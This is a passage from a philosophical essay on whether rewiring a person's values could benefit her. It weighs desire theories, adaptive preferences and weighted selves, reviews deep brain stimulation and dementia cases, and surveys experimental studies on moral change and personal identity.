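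Railton also held that a person's good must be able to engage her, meaning that she would find it at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of the facts. Otherwise something could count as good for her even if it could never appeal to her, however well she understood it. Ana can use this requirement to answer anyone who insists that a state is good for her regardless of what she could ever come to think of it. But it gives her little protection from surgeons, who can make almost anything engage her later self. It helps only if her good must engage an informed version of Ana as she is now, and requiring that again means choosing between the two selves.

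Bykvist doubts that information would bring a person's earlier and later desires into agreement, because even informed desires depend on her character and ideals, which the rewiring changes. We could guarantee agreement by defining an ideal self as one who wants only what is worth wanting. But the theory would then be about what is worth wanting, and her desires would add nothing to it.

David Sobel (1994) questioned whether anyone could be as fully informed as such theories require. The adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Someone who has lived in a modern city cannot also know what it is like to live in a closed religious community without having known anything else. The adviser might live the lives one after another, forgetting each before starting the next, but she would then need to recall them all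 without letting the memories affect one another. Ana's adviser would have a harder task, because she would presumably need a brain like the later self's to know what that self's happiness is like, and would then have to judge that happiness by Ana's values.

Connie Rosati (1995) questioned such an adviser's authority. Someone who had taken in so much information might have a very different personality, and the actual person could reasonably ask why she should care what this stranger wanted for her. The objection is especially strong in Ana's case, because fully informing her about the rewiring might require rewiring her.

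A more modest approach is to keep Ana's desires and make them more coherent, for example by removing conflicts between what she wants and what she wants to want. Coherence favours small changes, so it seems to rule out the desire machine. *The Desire Machine* objects that we revise our beliefs in response to observations, but nothing similar connects a coherent set of desires to the world. Growing up also involves much more than making the desires we had at five more coherent, and a person with no desires is perfectly coherent. Even if coherence gives people a reason to stay out of the machine, a desire theorist still has to admit that they would be better off after using it. This last objection is the most damaging if the question is what would be good for Ana.

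### Adaptive preferences

The later self might value its life only because it has no other. Jon Elster called preferences of this kind adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. They form when someone stops wanting what she can't have, without noticing that this is the reason. Elster contrasted this process with deliberately shaping one's own character.

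Amartya Sen was concerned about people who have been deprived for so long that they expect very little. He cited a 1944 survey from near Calcutta in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, although widows were generally treated worse. Martha Nussbaum (2000) described Indian women who had come to accept unequal pay or violence as normal. Both concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

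But adapting can be reasonable. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love choreography need not be deceiving herself. A person who never gave up an ambition would waste much of her life on things she couldn't have. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects when people use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. The dismissal assumes that disability makes people worse off, which is the point in dispute. We could use the same reasoning to dismiss any minority who say they are content. Barnes thinks we should believe disabled people's reports unless we have independent reason to think that something has distorted them.

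The judge should therefore not reject the later self's score of 9 simply because a change in circumstances gave the later self its values. But if the surgeons chose those values to obtain a high score, that is independent evidence of distortion, and it is a reason for suspicion that doesn't apply to most disabled people.

The later self's rating of 9 can be accurate without showing that the operation was a benefit. We can believe a woman with a disability when she says she has a good life, and still deny that a stranger who disabled her in her sleep did her a favour. Similarly, we could accept the 9 as an accurate report of how the later self is doing but give it less weight when deciding whether to create that self. Families face a related conflict when a relative with dementia is content with a life she once said she would never want.

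### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew suggests treating yourself as a group made up of your past, present and future selves. Each self's values get a weight, the weights add up to 1, and you choose the option with the highest weighted average score. If you don't know what will happen, you use your present beliefs about how likely each outcome is, rather than combining the beliefs of all your selves.

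In the simplest version for Ana, the earlier self has weight *w* and the later self has 1 − *w*, and both score both lives. One year then comes out as follows:

- The unaltered life is worth 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 3*w*.
- The rewired life is worth 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 7*w*.

The two lives are worth the same when 10*w* = 6, so *w* is 0.6 and each life is worth 4.8. If the earlier self has more weight than that, Ana should refuse. At 0.7, for example, the unaltered life is worth 5.1 and the rewired life 4.1. If the selves have equal weight, the unaltered life is worth 4.5 and the rewired life 5.5, so she should accept.

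This version counts the later self's score even for the life in which that self never exists. Pettigrew's own formula averages, for each outcome, only the scores of the selves the person has in that outcome. If Ana refuses and her values stay roughly as they are, all her selves score the unaltered life 6, so that life is worth 6. The rewired life is still worth 9 − 7*w*, so the two lives now tie when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights, the unaltered life is now worth more (6 against 5.5), and Ana should refuse. Whether she should have the operation can therefore depend on whether a merely possible self's score counts.

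The answer can also depend on how the judge sets the weights. If Ana is 40, has always had her present values and weights each year of her life equally, her selves before and after the operation count equally. But she might prefer to ignore her past. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. When a band invites her to join, it isn't obvious that her old ambition should count. Or Ana might give distant selves less weight because their ties to her are weaker, but also applying McMahan's discount would then count the weak ties twice.

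### Comparing one self's scores with another's

All these sums work only if a point means the same to both selves. Pettigrew compares averaging scores from different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. A person's choices reveal only her own scale. If Ana finds an outcome exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of her worst, it lies four-fifths of the way up her scale. But the numbers assigned to the top and bottom are arbitrary, and the later self's choices would not show how its scale compares with hers.

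John Harsanyi proposed comparing the wellbeing of different people by imagining being each of them and asking which you would rather be. L. A. Paul has argued that we cannot do this even for some of our own future selves, such as the parent we might become. Ana has even less chance of doing it for a mind that doesn't feel as humans do.

Another proposal sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Under that rule, a man who merely imagined a new and more horrible form of torture would count as valuing lemon ice cream more than before, because his old worst outcome would now score above 0.

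A third proposal is to find two outcomes that a person values as much after the change as before it. Pettigrew tests this on Aneri, who expects to value conformity more if she joins the police. Even if chocolate ice cream means the same to her as ever, a complete description of any outcome includes her career, which she would then value differently. But the difference that having chocolate instead of vanilla makes to an otherwise identical outcome may stay the same, and Pettigrew thinks a method based on such differences can work. For Ana, the judge might use the difference between a day with toothache and the same day without it, since pain depends so little on character.

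A fixed difference gives the judge a common unit but no common zero. The simplest version of the weighting needs only the unit, because it depends only on the gap between each self's two scores, which is 4 points for the earlier self and 6 for the later one. Adding 5 to both of the later self's scores would therefore leave the tie at 0.6. If comparing toothaches showed that each of the later self's points was worth only a third of one of Ana's, the later self's gap would be worth 2 and the tie would fall to 1/3. But Pettigrew's own formula also needs a common zero, as does comparing the 6 with the 9, because both set one self's score directly against the other's.

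### Bykvist's search for a stable standard

Bykvist rejects averaging across possible lives. He imagines a person with two possible lives, who would score both at −20 if she led the first and both at 20 if she led the second. If the scores of her two possible selves get equal weight whichever life she leads, the lives come out equally good, even though she would hate the first and love the second. Pettigrew's own formula avoids this result because it leaves out selves who never exist. But Bykvist's objection is broader. If Ana would love a life while living it and have no regrets, he sees no reason to mark it down because she would have disliked it had she led a different one.

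His own standard compares how much a person would favour each life while leading it. The life she would favour more is better for her. In the table, this means comparing the 6 with the 9, so the rewired life is better. The standard is stable because the answer is the same whichever life she chooses. The drawback is that her preference between the two lives no longer decides which is better for her, even if she would have the same preference in both. Bykvist (2010), in *Happiness in a Flux?*, finds that a similar choice between plausible principles arises for happiness, if happiness depends partly on a person's standards and those standards differ between the lives.

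Bykvist does not claim that his theory covers a case like Ana's. He assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life, whereas Ana's change partway through. He says that his theory doesn't cover the creation and satisfaction of new preferences, and he assumes that someone has already excluded any preferences that are irrational or not the person's own. Without that last assumption, his standard would recommend the desire machine. A judge applying his standard to Ana must therefore first decide whether values that surgeons installed can count as her own. If they can't, the 9 doesn't count, and the standard has no score for the rewired life.

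## What patients with altered brains show

Doctors already have to decide whether a mood or preference that comes from a device counts as the patient's own. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in chosen parts of the brain, and a stimulator implanted in the chest sends them a low current that a remote control can adjust or switch off. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease, other movement disorders and epilepsy and, according to *Losing Meaning*, experimentally for obsessive-compulsive disorder, anorexia and depression. It changes people much less than the rewiring would change Ana, but the patients are real, they can describe what happened to them, and doctors can often reverse the changes.

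### A choice between mania and immobility

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain, the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recalled that there was less and less room for a compromise as the disease advanced.

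While the brain stimulation was off and the patient was competent, his doctors asked him to choose where to live. He chose a psychiatric hospital, where he would be mobile but manic, over a nursing home, where he would be clear-headed but bedridden.

The case bears mainly on whose values should decide. The doctors let the Dutchman decide while he was competent, which seems right, but the same rule can't settle Ana's case because she and her later self may both be competent, and the later self may even reason better. The Dutchman's two states also probably agreed, since there is no sign that he wanted the stimulator off when he was manic. Ana and her later self disagree, since she scores a year of the rewired life at 2 and her later self scores it at 9.

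His choice also doesn't show that he thought mania was good for him, because the alternative was so bad and he may simply have wanted to walk. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt authentic when the stimulator was on and found life without it alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything the patient said.

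It is also much easier to believe that the patient was one man throughout, who still had his normal judgment but could not use it while manic, than that the current ended his existence and created someone else. If it had, the man who made the choice would have been sending a stranger to a psychiatric hospital, and turning the current down would have brought the first man back. Ana might likewise keep her old values, without having access to them, after a rewiring that her surgeons could reverse. She would not keep them if the rewiring destroyed the connections behind them, even if her later self behaved in exactly the same way in both cases.

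### Happiness at 4 volts

Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, treated a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the man needed a new battery for the implant, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety on a scale that went up to 10. The man's reported happiness rose with the voltage. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in a 2012 article, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* gives the details.

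| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, where both ratings were about normal. The next day the patient asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. The patient later stopped coming for check-ups.

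This case tests whether a high rating is a report of happiness. The man had a human brain, smiled broadly at 4 volts and compared the feeling to being high on drugs, so there is little reason to doubt that he felt very good. But nothing in his life had improved since the 2-volt setting, when he rated his happiness at 3. A hedonist can accept that he was happier anyway, while a life-satisfaction theorist would want to know whether he was rating his life or only his mood. At 5 volts he was both ecstatic and anxious, and the later self who gives a rating of 9 could have similarly mixed feelings.

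Synofzik's reason for refusing also suggests a functionalist doubt about the man's rating of 10. Happiness normally changes with how things are going. If the man had felt equally good after a wedding and a funeral, his state, however pleasant, would have played only part of happiness's usual role.

His request is harder to dismiss than one made during euphoria, because he made it at 3 volts, in a state he and his doctor had agreed was normal. But he remembered 4 volts, and he may have craved it without expecting to be better off, much as Heath's patients kept pressing their buttons. Synofzik and his colleagues did not think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical. They objected that there was no good evidence it would benefit the patient, and that the equipment and surgery cost at least $70,000. They also pointed out that patients don't choose the settings on their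 heart pacemakers. The comparison is weak, as Nautilus observes, because few patients understand heart rhythms but everyone knows something about their own moods.

A 1986 case report in the journal *Pain* suggests what can happen when nobody limits how much a patient stimulates her own brain. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a middle-aged American woman with chronic pain, and she could set the current herself. She found that the stimulation produced an erotic feeling and began to use it at almost full power. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and spent whole days stimulating herself. She had several episodes of irregular heartbeat and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Her family eventually pressed her to get help.

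Heath's sessions lasted only hours, so the woman's two years are better evidence about living with such a device. The stimulation apparently felt so good that she ignored her other discomforts. A hedonist would have to consider whether the pleasure outweighed everything she lost by pursuing it.

In these cases a person chose the setting, but adaptive, or closed-loop, devices read signals from the brain and adjust the stimulation automatically. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported testing such a device in a woman with severe depression. It detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with a few seconds of stimulation.

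In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about unwanted effects on personality and identity. One worried that someone could alter a patient's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously". An adaptive device can keep a patient's mood close to a target, but someone has to choose that target. If the patient chooses it before treatment, her later moods are set according to her earlier values. If she can revise it afterwards, she makes that decision in a mood the device has already affected.

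### Relieving misery and adding happiness

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist, says her treatment for severe depression moves patients "from minus 10 to 0". She and the surgeon Andres Lozano used electrodes to stimulate area 25, a small brain region that Mayberg had found to be overactive in depressed people. In 2003, their first patient suddenly felt a great calm, which she compared to going outside after a long winter and seeing the first shoots. The feeling disappeared when they switched off the current. In the longer term, patients improved gradually and without euphoria. One woman, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to tell her that they wouldn't.

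Schlaepfer disagrees with Mayberg about what depression is. He thinks its central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates the reward system to restore pleasure. For the judge, both treatments resemble Sharon's medication more than Ana's rewiring. They can benefit someone by ending a condition that prevents her from living by her own values. Ana already has a life she rates at 6 a year, so evidence that it is good to bring people out of misery is little help in judging whether it would be good for her to exchange that life for a stranger one.

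### Patients who no longer feel like themselves

A successful operation can still leave someone with a life that no longer suits them. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues assessed 29 patients before surgery and again after 18 to 24 months of brain stimulation. The patients moved much better, their quality of life improved and their cognition did not change significantly, but their social adjustment did not improve. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had been working before the operation returned to work.

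Patients describe the treatment in very different ways. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* quotes "a second birth" and "I no longer feel like myself", and adds that in many cases nobody notices any effect on the patient's personality. *Losing Meaning* reports that other patients said they felt like robots.

These remarks bear on how much of a later life counts as a gain, but hardly on whether the patient survives. Like the question about Baffles, "I no longer feel like myself" presupposes that the speaker still exists. It also shows that she still measures herself against who she was. Ana's later self might never complain of this, because the rewiring could remove that standard along with her old character. Her later self's not feeling estranged would therefore be poor evidence that Ana's ties to it were strong.

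The changes in the patients' marriages and careers fit Hawkins's point about Chloe, that a changed person may need new relationships and new work before she benefits from the change. But Schüpbach and his colleagues compared the patients with how they had been before surgery, so they could not separate the effects of the stimulation from those of getting better after years of illness. A marriage in which one partner has long nursed the other may suffer when the patient recovers, whatever the treatment.

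*Triple perspective*, a 2025 study, is more encouraging. Six months after surgery, 25 patients, their caregivers and their neurologists rated psychological improvement at about 60 per cent on average and physical improvement at over 75 per cent. Agreement between the three groups was moderate to good. But six months may be too soon for a marriage to fail. Participants also gave only one psychological and one physical rating, so the study could easily have missed the problems that Schüpbach found through long interviews.

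### How thin the evidence is

Philosophers have used a handful of such cases to support large claims about what deep brain stimulation (DBS) does to the self. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found far more theoretical papers than studies of patients. They argued that the idea that DBS changes personality had become an unchallenged narrative. This narrative could harm patients if it made them refuse a useful operation for fear of losing themselves.

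Reviews and opinion pieces still far outnumber original studies. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 papers from the previous decade. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two reported original quantitative data.

Recent measurements of personality are also hard to interpret. In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) compared 23 Parkinson's patients who had stimulation and medication, 23 who had medication only and 23 healthy people. They concluded that stimulation had no significant effect on personality, but the stimulation group scored lower on extraversion, averaging 23 against 27.6 for the medication-only group. Stimulation may not have caused the difference, because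 the stimulation group had also been ill for longer (17 years on average, against fewer than nine) and had more symptoms of depression. No one was tested before surgery, so the study can't show whether anyone's personality changed.

Larger trials with tests before and after surgery would help, but an average can hide opposite changes in different people. If half the patients became more outgoing and half less so, a trial could find no average change even though every patient had changed. Jonathan Pugh and colleagues discuss differing reactions to stimulation in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, their reply to Gilbert and colleagues. In the interviews they discuss, some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt that stimulation had made them more themselves, while others reported behaviour that felt alien.

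A personality questionnaire also can't show whether a change brought someone closer to who they are. *Becoming more oneself?*, which reports those interviews, concludes that asking themselves whether they like the change can help patients decide, but is not enough, because getting closer to your ideal self is different from becoming more yourself.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, propose that we judge authenticity by a person's values over time, not just at one moment. They distinguish authentic traits from authentic values, which matters in anorexia because the illness may affect what the patient values as well as what she does. On such an account, if a stimulator made a shy man sociable, his new trait could be authentic because he had always wanted to be that way. Ana's later self would have traits that fitted its values perfectly,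 but the surgeons would have installed both, so the judge would need to find some link between those values and her earlier ones.

Gilbert and colleagues are right that these cases don't show how often stimulation changes people. But the judge mostly needs to know what is possible. One well-documented patient is enough to show that a change in voltage can make someone report complete happiness, but not to predict how Ana would fare.

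### Margo and her earlier wishes

Dementia can change people much more deeply than stimulation usually does, and doctors cannot switch it off. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She painted the same picture over and over, enjoyed mystery novels without following the plots, and seemed to the student to be one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any serious illness if she developed dementia. This raises the question of whether doctors should treat her if she now caught pneumonia.

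Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which are in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which come from a person's judgments about what makes a life good, as when someone wants to teach because she thinks teaching is worthwhile. He thought critical interests matter more and can be fulfilled even if the person never feels or knows it. Margo's earlier refusal expressed a critical interest, and he believed dementia had left her with only experiential ones. So he concluded that it would be better for Margo herself to die.

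If Dworkin is right, the later self's contentment may count for little against Ana's settled view of what her life is for. But Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people have no such view and take life as it comes. Someone who signs a directive may also have little idea of what dementia will be like for her. Dresser thought doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, who enjoys her days and doesn't remember her earlier view.

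Agnieszka Jaworska defended the present patient differently in 1999, arguing that people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things as well as enjoy them, even if they have forgotten most of their past and form no new values. If so, they still have critical interests, and the conflict is no longer between a considered judgment and mere pleasure. Ana's later self would have an even stronger claim on these grounds, since it might defend its values at length.

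### Hawkins on a good that changes with the person

Jaworska's reply allows that the earlier values may still count. Hawkins (2014) argues in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that they don't count toward the patient's own good. Her example is Rupina, who understood that people with dementia can be content but still refused in advance any treatment for a potentially fatal illness. Rupina is now in the middle phase of Alzheimer's, enjoys her life and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. She has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Hawkins thinks treatment would be best for her.

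Competent adults often get what they want and find no value in it, so the earlier wish does not count merely because a competent adult formed it. Railton described an accountant who wanted above all to be a writer and then discovered that the life did not suit her. Hawkins argues that careful reflection makes a desire better evidence about someone's good, but that the desire can still be wrong.

Another way to defend the earlier wish is to divide Rupina into an earlier and a later self, each with its own interests. Hawkins tests this with Fariya, who spent years hoping to publish her poems but now wants to be a literary critic. People in her new profession don't take critics seriously if they are also published poets. Someone who published the old poems would harm her, and we conclude this without considering the young poet's interests at all. The objection also counts against Pettigrew's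 proposal when it gives weight to past selves. Hawkins adds that if we divide Rupina into selves with competing interests, it is unclear from whose point of view we could judge what is good for her overall.

Dworkin's own reason was that a life should make sense as a whole. He compared its last stage to the last scene of a play, which can spoil everything before it. McMahan reached a similar conclusion, though his discount alone would support treatment. Rupina's ties to her past are weak, so her time-relative interests lie mostly in the present and near future, and she wants to live. But McMahan thinks the value of a life as a whole can outweigh such interests, and he counts dementia as one of these cases.

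Hawkins answers with what she calls the nonalienness principle, which holds that something is intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. The response can be a feeling or a favourable judgment, so the principle does not assume hedonism. It also allows for things a person doesn't know about. A tennis player with an undetected tumour may already be badly off, since he would be devastated if he knew.

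Under the principle, a choice can be good for someone even if she doesn't welcome it now. If someone despises dancing but would love it after a few lessons, taking the lessons is a good choice for her now, although dancing is not yet good for her. Letting Rupina die can't be a good choice in this way, because she will never come to appreciate it.

A defender of Dworkin could reply that the shape of Rupina's life is good for her without being good at any particular time. Hawkins finds such timeless goods very strange and sees no need for them. She argues that even a lifelong pattern, such as devotion to one's family, begins to benefit a person at some point while she is alive. This part of her argument seems less secure than the rest, because someone who already believes that the shape of a life matters may not mind being unable to say when it benefits the person.

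Dworkin's side can also point out that Fariya changed her mind, whereas Rupina forgot her wish without ever giving it up. Hawkins replies that the reason for the change makes no difference to what is good for someone, because what matters is whether that person can still find any value in the thing. Hawkins takes no position on whether doctors should follow the directive anyway out of respect for the person who signed it.

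Her answer about Rupina is convincing, but it doesn't follow that Ana should accept the rewiring. Rupina's caregivers have to choose between her present life and her death, and they can't give her back her former mind. Before the operation, Ana is choosing between two lives. In the unaltered life she would still have friends and appreciate them, so friendship there passes the nonalienness test. One can agree that Rupina should have antibiotics and still think dementia was a disaster for her. If a drug could have prevented it, almost everyone would have wanted her to take it.

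A closer parallel is a case in which surgeons rewire Ana without her consent and can then change her back. The later self is content, with a welfare of 9 a year, and begs them not to. On Dworkin's view, Ana's old values could still count, because she never renounced them. For Hawkins, restoring Ana could be a good choice only if her life afterwards would be better for her, judged by the responses she would have then. With the original figures, her restored life would rate 6 a year against 9, so the judge should leave the later self alone if the 9 is accurate. But then anyone who alters a person thoroughly enough also removes the main reason for changing her back. Hawkins could say that respect for Ana's wishes requires the surgeons to restore her, even if that leaves her somewhat worse off.

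### How far these patients are from a non-human mind

None of the patients acquired a new way of feeling. Mayberg's patient compared her calm to early spring, and Synofzik's compared his euphoria to a drug. Other people could understand these feelings because human brains also produce them in other ways. Ana's later self might have no human feeling to compare its state with, which would make its reports much harder to check, even if it were honest and intelligent.

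Most of these patients were also seriously ill to begin with, so returning to ordinary life benefited them on almost any theory of wellbeing. Ana would be giving up an ordinary life. Margo and Rupina are closer to her in how deeply they changed, but they lost abilities, as Nagel's patient did, and Ana's later self may not have lost any.

The strange behaviour and the mania were unintended side effects, whereas Ana's operation is meant to give her new values. The Dutch patient provides the best evidence, because he had lived in both states before he chose between them. But both were human conditions, and he chose after his old judgment had returned. Ana has to choose before she has been in the new state, and nobody who has been in it can tell her what it is like.

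## How far judgments about changed people can be trusted

Most arguments about Ana's rewiring rest on reactions to imagined people. These reactions can depend on how someone tells the story, as Williams showed with his two descriptions of one operation. They can also be strong but hard to justify, as with Chloe's alteration. Psychologists and philosophers have tested such reactions by giving different groups versions of a story that differ in one detail.

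### Which changes seem to alter a person most

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. In one version he wakes up unchanged, and in each of the others he has lost one mental capacity. Participants rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

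| What Jim has lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of his conscience moved the average past the midpoint of 4, towards "not Jim".

In a second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it, from 0 to 100 per cent. Losing a moral trait averaged 61 per cent, losing a personality trait such as shyness 52, and losing desires, memories or perception about 40 or a little less. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent and losing the ability to recognise celebrities 19, so the importance of a capacity did not depend only on how it works.

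Parfit never said how much values should count relative to memories, but these ratings suggest how ordinary people would weigh them. Ana keeps her memories and loses her values, so most people would probably think she had changed greatly. They might think she had changed much less if the surgeons had replaced her tastes and ambitions but left her honest and kind.

*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly husbands and wives of patients, through online support groups. Some of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages honesty, empathy and self-restraint. Others had Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly attacks movement. Respondents rated whether the patient was still "the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal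 dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally. Across all the patients, moral change was by far the best predictor of whether someone seemed a different person. Loss of language had a small effect, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

These answers are more valuable than reactions to stories because the relatives knew the patients. But the same relative rated both the moral change and the change in identity, in one sitting and often years after the first symptoms. A wife who has come to resent her husband may overstate both changes.

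### Changes for the worse

Ratings like these suggest that a large enough moral change makes someone seem a different person. The usual example is Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848. In the familiar version of his story, which historians dispute, Gage went from being decent to being so unpleasant that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Gage changed for the worse, and Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked whether people would say the same of a man who had changed just as much for the better.

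In one study, 140 people read either a story in which a kind man named Phineas becomes cruel after an accident or one in which a cruel Phineas becomes kind. They then read that Art thinks Phineas is the same person but has changed, while Bart thinks the original Phineas no longer exists and someone else has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards "same person" either way, but less so when the change was for the worse.

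Tobia found the same pattern with a case of Parfit's. A young Russian with socialist ideals signs a document giving away the land he will inherit, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, because he believes a man without those ideals would no longer be him. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Another 140 people read either this story or a reversed one, in which the young man wants to keep the land and later wants to give it to the peasants. Their answers averaged 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one.

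The effect extends to decisions about what a changed person may do. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia described John, who has given researchers personal data that only he can ask them to destroy. After brain surgery changes his character, the patient asks them to destroy the data. People were less willing to let him decide if the surgery had made him cruel than if it had made him kind. The ratings were 3.80 and 2.77 respectively, with lower numbers meaning more agreement that the patient is John and may decide.

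The size of the change still matters. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, for better or worse, seems to disrupt identity more than memory loss does. It also reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give morality less extra weight, or none, so these judgments may depend partly on the character of the person making them.

A fall into cruelty may also simply look like a bigger change than a rise into kindness. Vilius Dranseika raised this possibility in the comments on Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* about Tobia's work. He suggested that people may expect character to improve over a lifetime, so that getting worse reverses the expected direction. In a small pilot study, he asked people how big the change in Phineas was, but nearly everyone in both groups rated it close to the top of the scale, so the study could not show whether one change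 seemed bigger.

Under the theories of survival discussed earlier, Ana is no more likely to survive if the new character is admirable. An animal, for example, stays alive whether it becomes kinder or crueller. So a judge who concludes that Ana is gone because the later self's life looks bad is making a mistake. He is also counting one objection twice, since he reports both that Ana is gone and that the result is poor when he has found only that he dislikes the result.

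The opposite mistake, believing that someone who has been improved is still the same person, may be more dangerous. Katrina Sifferd, introducing the Brains Blog symposium, worried that people would more readily let the state alter criminals' minds if they thought an improved offender was still the same man. Anyone who wants to rewire Ana will describe the later self as an improvement, and this may make it easier to believe that she will survive to enjoy it.

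### Two meanings of "the same person"

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that these experiments measure beliefs about qualitative identity (likeness), not numerical identity (being the same individual). As Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu summarise the objection in *The moral self and moral duties* (2020), it is natural to say that Jim is a different person if he loses his conscience, but nobody thinks this cancels his debts or means he needs a new passport.

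Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two meanings of "the same person". Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika explained the difference to Lithuanian participants, who were then much more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same individual than that he was the same in character.

English speakers have to be asked less directly. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's experiment and then asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. Among the 268 people whose answers they analysed, the direction of the change again affected answers to the original question, which averaged 3.32 when the man became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. But 92 per cent of those who read about the change to cruelty, and 93 per cent of those who read about the change to kindness, counted only one person. Nearly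 everyone also agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character.

A second experiment, with 171 people, used Jim's transplant. Participants were less inclined to call him "still Jim" if he had no memories or no conscience. Yet 91 per cent counted one person when he had no memories and 93 per cent when he had no conscience, compared with 86 per cent when his mind was unchanged. These differences were not statistically significant, so neither loss made people more likely to think someone else had replaced him.

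Everett and colleagues tried to answer Starmans and Bloom by asking about duties. People have duties to their own mother that they do not have to someone who merely resembles her, so if moral change reduces those duties, it may be affecting beliefs about who she is. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's, and that doctors could save only one of the two patients. If the patients had lost their consciences, 23 per cent said they would save neither, compared with 5 per cent if the patients had lost their memories and 7 per cent if their minds were unchanged.

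This result is suggestive, but a simpler explanation is that people may not want to save someone who has no conscience, whoever he is. In a second study, 288 people decided which patient to care for at home, and this time a patient who had lost his conscience did not seem less like the loved one than a patient with memory loss. Everett and colleagues concede that their design cannot fully separate similarity from identity.

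The counting answers are the better evidence about whether Ana would survive, and they support the view that she would. They are not conclusive, because participants may have counted only bodies, and a follower of Parfit could say that they counted wrongly. Also, none of the stories described a mind that had stopped feeling as humans do.

The other meaning of "same person" still matters to Ana because how different she seems may affect how much of the later life counts as a gain for her now, even though it has little bearing on whether she survives. If a judge uses such impressions to estimate McMahan's multiplier, the direction of the change could distort the estimate. A later self with a worse life would seem less closely tied to Ana, so the judge would mark that life down once for being worse and again for seeming less hers.

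### Feeling good and living badly

The word "happy" causes a similar problem. In 2011 Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe described a woman named Maria who enjoys her days and feels good nearly all the time. In one version she is a devoted mother, and in the other she goes to parties and tries to date celebrities. People were less willing to call the second Maria happy, although both had the same pleasant feelings. When the stories described bad feelings instead, her way of life made little difference to whether people called her unhappy.

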